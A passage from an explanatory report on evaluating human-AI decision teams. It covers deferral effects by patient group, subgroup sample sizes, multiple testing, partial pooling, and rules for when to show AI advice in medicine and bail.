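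The network that chooses between the classifiers often picked the one for the wrong group. Of the skin lesion images it sent to a sex-specific classifier at 50% coverage, about 30% went to the one for the other sex. This did little harm, because each classifier also worked reasonably well on the other group.

The clinicians were simulated. They were right on 92% to 98% of images, and their errors were random, so they were as accurate on difficult images as on simple ones. Their accuracy also couldn't change with the mix of deferred cases or with what the system told them. The results show that the method can allocate cases well among experts whose accuracy is high and fixed, but a hospital would need to test it with its own doctors.

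### Measuring the effect of deferral in each group

A hospital that already uses a deferral system will want to know whether handing cases to doctors helps each group of patients. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure this in two situations.

In the easier one, the hospital has the model's answers to the deferred cases as well as the doctors'. The effect of deferral in a group is then

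$$\tau_g = \text{doctors' accuracy on the group's deferred cases} - \text{model's accuracy on the same cases}$$

The change in a group's overall accuracy equals $\tau_g$ times the share of the group's cases that the system defers. It is useful to report both $\tau_g$ and this change.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deferred cases | 200 | 100 |
| Model right on deferred cases | 110 | 60 |
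| Doctors right on deferred cases | 150 | 65 |
| Effect on deferred cases | +20 points | +5 points |
| Change in the group's overall accuracy | +4 points | +0.5 points |

Women gain less here because the system defers fewer of their cases and because doctors improve less on the model's answers to those cases. A different deferral threshold might address the first problem, and a different doctor or better training might address the second.

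Palomba and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays that might show cloudy areas in the lung. The effect reached 26 points for men at 80% coverage. It was positive but smaller for women, and not statistically significant at any coverage. Their conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women is too strong. The test set contained fewer than 900 images, so only about 175 were deferred at 80% coverage, and a real benefit for women could easily fail to reach significance with so few. The effect for both sexes together at that coverage was 21 points, which implies an effect of about 13 to 16 points for women if they made up 40% to 50% of the deferred images.

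The human answers in that dataset also came from experts who were not responding to a deferral. The comparison therefore measures what would happen if doctors decided deferred cases as they decide any others. A hospital can avoid this assumption by using the decisions its doctors make after the system defers to them.

In the harder situation, the auditor doesn't have the model's answers to the deferred cases, perhaps because the system's owner won't release them. The auditor can then compare cases just below and just above the deferral threshold, which economists call regression discontinuity. Suppose the system gives each case a score and defers those scoring 0.60 or more. Cases at 0.59 and 0.61 should be about equally difficult, but the model decides the first and a doctor the second. If the model is right on 70% of cases just below the threshold and doctors are right on 78% of those just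 above it, deferral raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points near the threshold.

The same comparison works for a hospital where doctors used to decide every case and a model now decides some of them. The hospital doesn't know what doctors would have decided in the model's cases, so it can't compare their decisions with the model's directly.

This method estimates the effect only at the threshold. The effect could be very different for the cases with the highest scores, where doctors might help most. A small group may also have hardly any cases near the threshold. Even for whole datasets, many of the estimates by Palomba and colleagues were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

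The method also assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. Auditors can't prove this, but they can look for signs that it is false by checking whether patients' characteristics jump at the threshold, whether cases bunch up on one side of it, and whether the method finds "effects" at false thresholds where nothing happens. When Palomba and colleagues ran such checks on galaxy images, they found effects at false thresholds. Most of the scores were nearly identical, so a tiny difference in score could separate very different images.

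Both methods need the correct answer for each case, so selective labels can prevent either from working. They also assume that the result for one case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers, but the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that it does. An estimate of the effect therefore applies to the mix of cases people were seeing at the time. If a hospital changes the threshold for one group, it also changes the mix of cases its doctors see, so it should measure the effect again for every group.

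## How large must a subgroup study be, and which groups should it test?

Palomba and colleagues had too few deferred X-rays to tell whether deferral helps women. Most studies of human-AI teams have this problem with small groups. Evaluators can calculate beforehand how many cases they need, though the number is often discouragingly large.

### Counting the cases

Suppose a trial shows advice in a random half of cases. Accuracy is around 80%, and the evaluator wants to detect a change of four percentage points. By convention, the trial should have a 5% chance of a false alarm if advice has no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (its *power*). Each arm of the trial, with or without advice, then needs

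$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.32}{0.0016} \approx 1{,}570$$

cases, where $p$ is the accuracy and $d$ the change. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Halving $d$ quadruples the requirement.

Showing that one group's gain differs from everyone else's is harder still, because both gains have sampling error. If the group makes up a share $g$ of cases, detecting a four-point difference requires $1{,}570/[g(1-g)]$ cases per arm.

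| What the trial should detect | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| A 4-point change in average accuracy | 1,570 |
| A 4-point change in a group with 10% of cases | 15,700 |
| A 4-point difference between that group's gain and everyone else's | 17,400 |
| A 4-point change in a group with 1% of cases | 157,000 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises that testing such differences, known as interactions, takes about four times the sample needed for the average effect. That multiple is right for two groups of equal size, but it rises to eleven when one group makes up 10% of the sample. The guidelines also recommend a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims, which raises every number in the table by about 70%.

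Measuring changes in missed diagnoses takes even larger studies, because only ill patients can have a diagnosis missed. If 10% of the group's patients are ill, detecting a four-percentage-point change in the share of illnesses caught takes 15,700 patients from the group in each arm, or 157,000 patients overall.

### Cases that share a decision-maker

These figures treat every case as independent, but a careless doctor makes many mistakes and a careful one makes few. The intra-class correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between decision-makers. If each person works only with advice or only without it, and decides $m$ cases, the requirement grows by a factor of

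$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 50 cases per person and $\rho = 0.02$, the factor is 1.98, so each arm needs about 3,110 cases instead of 1,570, or about 62 people. Giving each person more cases has diminishing returns because one person's cases are never worth more than $1/\rho$, or 50, independent ones. A trial with 30 people per arm would have the equivalent of at most 1,500 independent cases per arm, so it could not reach the target however many cases each person reviewed.

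For a subgroup, $m$ is the number of that group's cases each person decides. If five of each doctor's 50 cases belong to the group, the factor is only 1.08, but reaching the 1,700 cases takes about 340 doctors per arm. Randomising cases within each doctor's workload removes the effect of differences in general skill, though doctors can still differ in how much they gain from advice.

### Getting by with fewer cases

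In a paired design, the same person decides each case before and after seeing the advice. The requirement then depends on how many answers change. If advice corrects a share $b$ of answers and spoils a share $c$, the number of cases is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(b + c - d^2)}{d^2}, \qquad d = b - c$$

If advice corrects 8% of answers and spoils 4%, a study that records people's answers before and after they see the advice needs about 580 cases, compared with 1,570 in each arm of a two-arm study. If advice corrects 16% and spoils 12%, the net gain is still 4 percentage points, but the before-and-after study needs about 1,370 cases. The drawback of this design is that people may stick to their first answer.

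Researchers who can choose their cases can also oversample the small group. If half of the cases come from that group, comparing the two groups' gains takes 6,280 cases per arm instead of 17,400. Researchers have to weight each group by its true share to get the overall average. But the galaxy experiment suggests that people's accuracy depends on the mix of cases they see, so oversampling could change the behaviour the study is meant to measure.

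The weights are correct only if researchers know how likely each case was to enter the sample. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) sampled people's ratings of chatbot responses. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be drawn as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Larger samples didn't remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A hospital that reviews mainly the cases patients complain about would have the same problem.

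Adjusting for factors that predict the result in advance, such as case difficulty, also reduces the number of cases a study needs. *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) recommends this adjustment for small subgroups. If the predictors explain 30% of the variation in results, the study needs about 30% fewer cases.

### When nothing significant turns up

Suppose a trial has 1,570 cases per arm, enough to detect the average change, and 157 of them come from the minority. If advice lowers accuracy in the minority by four points, the trial has only about a 14% chance of detecting the loss. The margin of error is about nine points either way, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with serious harm. To reach significance, the estimated loss would have to be about nine points, more than twice the true loss.

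A finding of "no significant difference" in a small group is therefore not evidence of equality. To show that advice is safe for a group, evaluators should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then test whether they can rule it out. If advice has no effect, ruling out a four-point loss takes about 1,240 of the group's cases per arm. For a group that makes up 10% of cases, showing that its gain is within four points of everyone else's, in either direction, takes about 19,000 cases per arm across all groups.

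Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can find no disparity because none exists, because it looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same in each case. In their tests, they grouped synthetic patients in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance. The number of significant results for each grouping had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and of 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

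Small subgroups are common. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two clinical models across 156 patient subgroups, only 57 of which had adequate power. In its simulations, the usual 95% intervals were too narrow for groups of fewer than about 100 patients.

### Testing many groups

If advice affects none of the groups and the tests are independent, a hospital that tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the hospital would test each group at the 0.25% level. But this also makes the study more likely to miss real harm. In a group with 1,570 cases per arm, the chance of detecting a real four-point change falls from 80% to 41%.

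The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues use, is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. Evaluators rank the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the $k$-th with $0.05k/20$. Suppose the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.009, and the rest are large. Their thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the method flags all four groups, while Bonferroni flags only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice for a safety check, because a false alarm leads to another study, while a missed loss leaves patients worse off.

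The best protection is to test fewer groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing them for theoretical reasons before seeing the data, and labelling any others as exploratory. It also recommends testing the difference between groups directly. If advice helps everyone by four points, a large trial may show a statistically significant gain in the majority but not in the minority, and a careless reader would conclude that advice helps only the majority.

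### Borrowing strength from other groups

Partial pooling is a way to report every group without treating each noisy estimate as fact. It moves a group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves it further if the estimate is less precise. The weight on the group's own result is

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much true gains vary between groups (their standard deviation) and $s$ is the standard error of the group's estimate. Suppose the average gain is six points, $\sigma$ is two points, and two groups each appear to lose four points.

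| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per arm | 200 | 3,200 |
| Estimated gain | −4 | −4 |
| Standard error | 4 | 1 |
| Weight on the group's own result | 20% | 80% |
| Gain after pooling | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| 95% interval after pooling | 0.5 to 7.5 | −3.8 to −0.2 |

The small group's loss is probably mostly due to chance, but some of the large group's loss is probably real. Pooling matters most when evaluators search for the worst group. If 20 groups all had the same true gain and standard errors of four points, the worst would still appear about 7.5 points below average. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) shows that this general kind of pooling is critical for drawing sound conclusions after such a search.

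But pooling can also hide the loss that an evaluator is looking for. If the small group actually loses four points, the pooled estimate will typically be a four-point gain, with an interval that excludes any loss. That estimate comes mostly from the assumption that groups differ little, so it's important to publish the unpooled estimates too.

Pooling towards a better target than the overall average makes this less likely. When Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, pooling towards a common average barely helped. Most of the improvement came from adding other information, such as how well earlier models had done on each type. In the chatbot ratings, pooling with such information narrowed the intervals from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale for the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates. For a human-AI team, the AI's own accuracy in each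 group would be natural information to add, because evaluators can often measure it on many more cases than people have time to decide.

### Overlapping groups and missing labels

Intersections are hard to test because two groups that each make up 10% of cases may share only 1% of all cases. The interim data from Dane County contained only about 150 cases of non-white women across both halves of the trial. Harm can still be greatest at these intersections. Roy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, in which chest X-ray models missed disease most often in patients who belonged to several disadvantaged groups. A sensible compromise is to name one or two intersections in advance and use partial pooling for the rest, starting from what the separate results for race and sex would predict.

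Records often don't show who belongs to a group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the US. Fewer than 4% of the devices provided information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors and fewer than 19% on age subgroups.

Guessing group membership from information such as a surname or postcode can hide a subgroup's loss. Suppose advice improves results by six points for the majority but worsens them by four points for a minority that makes up 10% of people. The guess correctly labels 80% of the minority, but also labels 5% of the majority as minority. Only 64% of the people labeled as minority then belong to that group, and the average loss among everyone with that label is 0.4 points instead of four.

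Published guidelines ask for subgroup results. Bissoto and colleagues cite TRIPOD+AI, which covers reports on prediction models, and FUTURE-AI and PROBAST+AI, which call for systematic checks for bias. But guidelines for model reports don't settle what a report on a human-AI team should include. A useful one would give each group's accuracy with and without advice, the uncertainty intervals, the numbers of cases and decision-makers, and the smallest change the study could have detected. It would also state which groups the researchers chose in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends reporting the intra-class correlation, which later researchers need to plan their own trials.

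Guidelines alone may not change much. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on bias is declining, and developers told them that social-impact disclosures get low priority unless they help sell a product or meet a legal requirement.

### Groups nobody named

The groups for which an AI works badly may not match any label in the records. To find such groups, Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, then clustered 22,281 test images into 15 groups using the model's predictions and image features extracted by a separate, general-purpose model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as age, race and camera angle.

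Much of that contrast comes from one group, in which the model diagnosed an enlarged heart in nearly every patient. About 61% of these patients had one, so the model was right about 61% of the time. Because the clustering used the model's predictions, this group mostly shows that many of the model's positive diagnoses are wrong. Without this group, accuracy ranges from 76% to 92%, which is barely wider than the range for the named groups.

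The share of enlarged hearts that the model caught ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across the named groups. The clustering also explains part of this spread, because a cluster of mostly negative predictions will contain many missed cases. Some clusters had a feature that a hospital could check. For example, one of the worst contained many patients with pacemakers. For other clusters, the researchers found no explanation in the records.

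People can easily misinterpret discovered groups. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), 15 participants looked at sets of images that a model got wrong. They often found a description that fitted most of a set, but the model didn't necessarily do badly on all images that fitted it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered groups as hypotheses to test on every example of the concept.

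A test also needs new data. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) gives an example from a 408-patient trial of two drugs for septic shock. An algorithm found that the treatment effect seemed to depend on blood potassium levels, and several other methods agreed. But they all used data from the same patients, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (*P* = 0.12).

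Few researchers have looked for subgroups where human-AI teams fail, rather than where models fail. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm finds clusters of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each cluster in words. Teaching people these descriptions made some teams more accurate at detecting objects and answering questions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) scores individual cases by how much the AI's prediction could add to the person's judgement. An evaluator could cluster cases by these scores, or by whether the AI's advice corrected or spoiled the person's answer, and then test the resulting groups on held-out cases.

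### Cases that only people can tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start from what algorithms can't do. They look for sets of cases that seem the same to every algorithm under consideration, and then check whether people can tell those cases apart. Formally, a set $S$ is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm $f$,

$$|\text{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \leq \alpha$$

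where $X$ is the recorded data, $Y$ the correct answer and $\alpha$ a small number. Within the set, no algorithm's predictions rise and fall much with the truth. If a person's answers $\hat{Y}$ do, the person knows something that the algorithms have missed.

The researchers prove that predicting $Y$ from the person's answers within the set then beats every one of the algorithms. It lowers the squared error by at least $4\,\text{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$. Suppose half the patients in a set are ill, and a doctor correctly classifies 70% of the ill and 70% of the healthy. The covariance is 0.1, so, ignoring the $2\alpha$ term, the squared error falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

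With a handful of algorithms, such sets are easy to find, because patients who get the same answers from every algorithm belong in the same set. Alur and colleagues tried this with eight models for detecting collapsed lungs, using 500 chest X-rays. On average, three radiologists did no better than the models. But every model predicted a collapsed lung for 148 of the patients, and the radiologists could partly tell which of them didn't have one.

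| | Collapsed lungs identified | Healthy lungs identified | Right answers out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 100% | 0% | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 107 |

The last column, calculated from the reported rates, shows that handing these patients to a radiologist would have lowered accuracy or hardly changed it. The radiologists' answers are more useful as extra evidence. Without them, each patient had a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. The chance rose to 79% if radiologist 1 agreed with the models and fell to 49% if radiologist 1 disagreed, which might justify another test.

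Results were similar for two other conditions, and the sample was too small to tell for two more. The correct answers were the majority votes of five other radiologists, so some of what the three appeared to know may have been habits that radiologists share. A newer model might also distinguish patients whom these eight could not.

The method also eases the problem of small groups. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied it to emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient. Grouping 2,893 patients by whether they matched on all nine gave 669 groups, most with only a few patients, and a Bonferroni correction for 669 tests leaves little chance of detecting anything. The method instead grouped patients whom no simple decision tree could usefully separate, which gave seven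 groups.

Doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still carried information within these seven groups, although adding them to the algorithm's predictions didn't significantly reduce the average error. One possible policy left decisions about a single group of patients to doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions. It would have admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need it, compared with 77.0% for doctors alone, but only 97.4% of those who did, below the 99% expected under clinical guidelines. The researchers evaluated 2,187 such policies on the same 724 patients, so the best results are probably due in part to luck, and a hospital would have to test its chosen policy on new patients.

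## Should AI advice be shown for every group?

After a subgroup evaluation, a hospital or court can show the advice, withhold it, change it, or let the AI decide alone. Comparing the accuracy of the person, the AI and the team in each group narrows the choice. In the worked example of corrections and new mistakes, showing the advice was best for the majority. For the minority, withholding it would have been better, and changing it so that people followed much less of the wrong advice would have been better still. Letting the AI decide makes sense only where it is more accurate than both the person and the team and the law allows it.

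A rule for showing AI advice can use anything known about a case beforehand, and group membership may not be the most useful fact.

### Learning a rule from a trial

A trial that shows advice in a random half of cases, like the one in Dane County, also contains the data needed to learn such a rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues look for the rule that minimises the classification risk. One could instead minimise crimes subject to a cap on how often judges set cash bail, but they point out that nobody knows where to set the cap.

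The simplest version scores each case. If both kinds of error count equally, a released defendant scores +1 if they offend and −1 if they don't, and a detained defendant scores 0. The analyst doubles every score, because each half of the trial contains half the cases, and reverses the sign where the judge saw no advice. The average score in any large set of cases then estimates how much advice changes the error rate in that set. The missing outcomes cancel, as they do in the overall comparison.

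The best rule is the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \pi(x_i)\,\hat\Delta_i$$

where $\hat\Delta_i$ is the score of case $i$, and $\pi(x_i)$ is 1 if the rule would show advice for a case with details $x_i$ and 0 if it wouldn't. The sum therefore includes only the cases where judges would see the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a refined score that also draws on predictions from similar cases, which reduces the noise.

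Suppose a large trial gives these invented results.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Change in error rate with advice | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, low risk score | 60% | +1 point | +0.60 |
| Majority, high risk score | 30% | −5 points | −1.50 |
| Minority, low risk score | 6% | +6 points | +0.36 |
| Minority, high risk score | 4% | −3 points | −0.12 |

Three possible rules would change the error rate as follows.

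| Rule | Majority | Minority | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the advice | −1.0 | +2.4 | −0.66 |
| Withhold it from the minority | −1.0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Show it only for high scores | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.62 |

Withholding advice from the minority removes that group's loss, but showing advice only for high scores is better for both groups and needs no group labels. This result depends on the numbers, because if advice also harmed high-scoring minority cases, this rule would still have the lowest total but would harm the minority. A sum over all cases gives little weight to a small group, so a court that wants to protect such a group has to add that protection as a condition.

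Data from a real trial are also noisy, so a search over many rules tends to find one that did well partly by chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the learned rule can be than the best rule of the same type. The limit is looser when the search allows more complicated rules. For many types of rule, the part of the limit due to this complexity shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

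### When should a judge simply follow the AI?

A rule could also specify when judges should follow the algorithm's recommendation instead of deciding for themselves. Such a rule is harder to learn, because the trial gives only a range for the difference in risk between the algorithm and the judges.

Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore use the worst value in the range in their calculation. Suppose following the algorithm would change the error rate by between −8 and −1 points for one kind of case, and by between −15 and +3 points for another. A rule that can treat the two kinds separately would follow the algorithm only for the first, where even the worst possibility is an improvement.

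This rule is cautious about replacing judges, but it isn't neutral. If judges detain many members of one group out of prejudice, against the algorithm's advice, the missing outcomes make it harder to justify overruling them, and the rule will tend to leave decisions about that group to the judges. The researchers mention another criterion, minimax regret, which compares the largest loss each choice could cause. In the second kind of case, following the algorithm could lose three points and not following it could lose 15, so this criterion favours following it.

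### The rules for bail

In Dane County, the researchers looked for rules for when to show advice, using new crime as the outcome and basing the rules only on the score's two ratings and its flag for violent crime. They required each rule to be consistent. For example, a rule that shows advice at one level of risk can't withhold it at a higher one.

The best rule showed judges the recommendation only if the defendant had the violence flag and relatively high ratings for the other two risks. The rule for when to follow the recommendation covered similar cases. About 300 of the 1,891 defendants had the flag, so the first rule would show judges the recommendation in at most 16% of cases.

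The gains were tiny. The first rule lowered the misclassification rate by one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation. The second lowered it by 0.4 points in the worst case compared with never following the recommendation. These estimates are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rules to do well on the same data they used to estimate the gains. They are also far smaller than the trial's margin of error of roughly seven points for the average effect of advice. The results give reason to doubt that most of these judges needed the score, but they are not a reliable guide to who should get it.

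The rules do not use race or sex, although the researchers used both to adjust their estimates. The article reports the improvement only for all defendants together, so a rule could still help one group and harm another.

Under such a rule, a judge who saw no recommendation would also know that the defendant was not among the riskiest, and might become more lenient. The trial didn't measure that response. It withheld recommendations at random, so judges could infer nothing about a defendant from a missing one.

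### Predicting designs nobody has tested

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) account for what people infer from the advice they get. They start from one curve, $V(x)$, the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability $x$ of being true. They call it a "sufficient statistic" because, under their assumptions, the curve is all a designer needs to know about how people respond.

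The AI's probabilities must be calibrated. If it decided alone, it would then be right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available from showing $x$ to a person or automating the case is

$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\ x,\ 1-x\}$$

The curve $V$ also predicts the effect of vaguer advice. If a screen shows only "likely true" for statements whose AI probabilities average 81%, people should be right with probability $V(0.81)$. If it shows nothing and 65% of all statements are true, they should be right with probability $V(0.65)$. This assumes that only the probability matters, so people told "70%" must do as well as people told that the AI's figure is equally likely to be 50% or 90%.

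To estimate the curve, the researchers asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw probabilities from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but not always on the same statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following the AI.

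The researchers then tested five designs on new participants, including three that nobody in the first stage had seen in any form.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, no AI probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide, three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide, exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people get no probability for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
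| AI decides when confident, people see the probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were close. For the three-level signal, the curve predicted 73% accuracy at the lowest level, which matched the experiment. Reusing the answers people gave without the AI would have predicted 61%. The largest prediction error was for people shown no AI probability, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them.

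When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. When the AI was not allowed to decide any cases by itself, showing its probability added 3.5 points. Whether to withhold advice therefore depends partly on whether the AI may decide cases alone. A current model would be confident about far more of these statements. The same curve could predict the results with a new model if people responded to its probabilities in the same way.

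People's main mistake was overconfidence in their own information. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their underuse of the AI's information. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so a design that suits laypeople may not suit specialists.

The researchers also tried tailoring the rule to different kinds of users. The curve varied with how well people understood the instructions, how hard they worked and how accurate they were at first, but separate rules barely improved the predicted accuracy. They reason that a rule tuned to the average user loses little when users differ slightly from that average. That reasoning would not hold if advice helped one group and harmed another.

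An AI can be calibrated overall but not within a subgroup of cases. Suppose that for one topic, statements the AI rates at 80% are true only 65% of the time. Automating these judgments would give 65% accuracy. According to the curve, people who saw an accurate rating of 65% would be right 67.3% of the time, so the system should hand these statements to people. The designer has to check calibration by topic to find such cases.

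### Training the model for the team

Developers can also change the advice itself by training the model for the team's results instead of its own accuracy. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, proposed this for a user who either accepts a recommendation or spends effort solving the case personally. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the effort of solving a case subtracts 0.5, a user who always solves cases correctly should accept only recommendations with at least 75% confidence. Below that level, the user solves the case, so the model's accuracy doesn't affect the team's result. Training can therefore give up accuracy on doubtful cases to gain more on cases where the user will accept the recommendation.

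The researchers tested two types of model on four real datasets about credit, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. The human-AI team's expected score, calculated as if the model's probabilities were correct, rose in six of the eight tests. But its actual score, based on right and wrong answers, fell in all eight.

On the reoffending data and one of the credit datasets, both scores ended at almost exactly 0.5, which is what the team would get if the user ignored the model and solved every case. Training therefore seems to have produced a model that was almost never confident enough to be useful. The users were also simulated and always acted rationally.

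*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models behaviour more realistically. In its model, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they are unsure, their probability of following the AI depends on how often it agreed with them in the confident cases. If it contradicted them in 30% of those cases, they follow it 70% of the time. Contradicting people's confident mistakes therefore makes them less likely to follow the AI when they are unsure.

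The researchers conclude that one model can't both imitate people well where they are confident and be accurate where they are unsure. They train a separate model for each job and show the advice of whichever is more confident. On pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, team accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 69.1% for a standard model and 70.9% for a single model trained for the team.

No real teams took part in this test either. The researchers estimated people's answers and confidence from 4,644 annotations of 500 images, and simulated how people would respond to advice. By itself, the pair of models was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the standard model, so much of the improvement may come from better advice rather than greater trust. The AI alone would have been more accurate than the team.

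The only evidence about groups comes from invented college applicants. Test scores were a better guide to ability than school grades for a privileged group, while grades were better for an underprivileged group. Using two models helped most when the groups were the same size, and less when one group was much larger or the group labels contained errors.

That average could make the method look least useful in the cases where a minority most needs it. In a simplified version of the paper's mathematics, a model's loss for a group grows with the square of its distance from the best model for that group. A single model trained on everyone then ends up close to the majority's best model.

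| | Gain per case, larger group | Gain per case, smaller group | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Groups of 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The units are arbitrary. When the minority makes up only 10% of cases, the average gain from a second model falls by almost two-thirds, but the minority's own gain more than triples.

The imitating model could harm groups that people misjudge. If doctors are confidently wrong about a disease on dark skin, the model will learn to agree with them. This does no harm in the simulation, where confident people never change their minds. Real doctors sometimes do, so their patients would lose the benefit of accurate advice that might have corrected the diagnosis.

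### The case against rules that name a group

The most direct rule would show advice for one group and withhold it for another, but discrimination law is an obstacle. US courts apply their strictest test to government rules that classify people by race, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. A lender that showed loan officers AI advice only for white applicants would struggle to defend the practice, even if an experiment showed that the advice led to more mistakes about Black applicants. Rules based on the user's training, such as showing advice only to generalists, raise far fewer legal problems.

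Withholding AI advice from a group can also stigmatize its patients. If they are told that the AI doesn't work for people like them, they may conclude that the hospital bought the tool for somebody else. Withholding advice can make the hospital less eager to fix the model, and it deprives the group of the advice that would have been right.

One argument for withholding AI advice for some groups is that showing everyone the same advice is not equal treatment in any useful sense if it makes one group's diagnoses worse. This seems right when the harm is large and well established, at least until the hospital can repair the model. The argument is much weaker when the evidence is one noisy subgroup estimate, since the hospital would then be treating people differently based on a result that may be due to chance.

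A hospital without group labels can still withhold advice by group if it guesses membership from a surname or postcode, as in the earlier example. If it withholds advice from everyone it labels as minority, the minority's average loss shrinks from 4 points to 0.8, while the majority's gain falls from 6 to 5.7. The overall average gain rises only from 5.0 to 5.05, so the rule's effect is clear only when results are reported by group. But the hospital would be guessing people's race to decide how to treat them, which makes the legal and ethical objections worse.

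Finally, people's behaviour can change once they know the rule. Agarwal and colleagues consider exaggerating the AI's probabilities to offset people's weak response to them, but warn that the benefit may fade as people learn that the numbers are inflated. Advice designed to be agreeable could lose its effect too. People may also learn from feedback how accurate the AI is, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). A group that trusts the AI too much in a trial may later trust it less, and withholding advice would remove the group's chance to learn.

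### Using the model's uncertainty instead

A rule could decide whether to show advice based on the model's uncertainty about each case, regardless of group membership. The best design in the fact-checking experiment did this. Such a rule addresses sparse data directly, because it can withhold advice for an unusual case in the majority group and show it for a familiar case in the minority group. It also needs no group labels in use.

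A rule that uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to show advice works only if that uncertainty is accurate within each group. Where a model makes confident mistakes about a minority, the rule will show the harmful advice or, worse, let the AI decide. The designer therefore still needs group labels to test the rule, even if the rule never uses them. Using labels only for testing seems the best compromise for most hospitals and courts, and the fairness-aware deferral system PecMan similarly uses labels only in training. This approach doesn't remove every legal risk, because European law on indirect discrimination also covers neutral rules that put one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

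A model's uncertainty also doesn't measure how people respond to its advice. In the skin-diagnosis experiment, the model was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but generalists seem to have accepted less of its correct advice when the skin was dark. A rule based on uncertainty would treat both kinds of image alike, so the gap would remain. Withholding advice for dark skin would take away the help those patients did get. A better response is to change the advice, for example by adding pictures of the suggested disease on dark skin, and to test whether generalists then accept more correct suggestions without accepting more wrong ones.

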